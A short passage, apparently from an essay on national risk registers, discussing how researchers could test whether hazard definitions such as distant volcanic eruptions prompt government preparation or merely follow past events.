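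All the governments in the European survey answer the same questions, so a researcher could compare them to check whether those whose airspace closed in 2010 were more likely to add volcanoes to their lists than those whose airspace stayed open. Internal records of proposed and rejected risks would be more useful, because they would show whether officials rejected a hazard under a rule or never discussed it.

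The UK may soon provide a clearer test, if officials start using several scenarios for each risk from 2027. If they write one about a distant eruption that ruins harvests, and the government then pays for food reserves before any such eruption happens, that would be strong evidence that definitions can prompt preparation. If the scenario appears only after a year of failed harvests, the explanation that definitions follow events will look much stronger.
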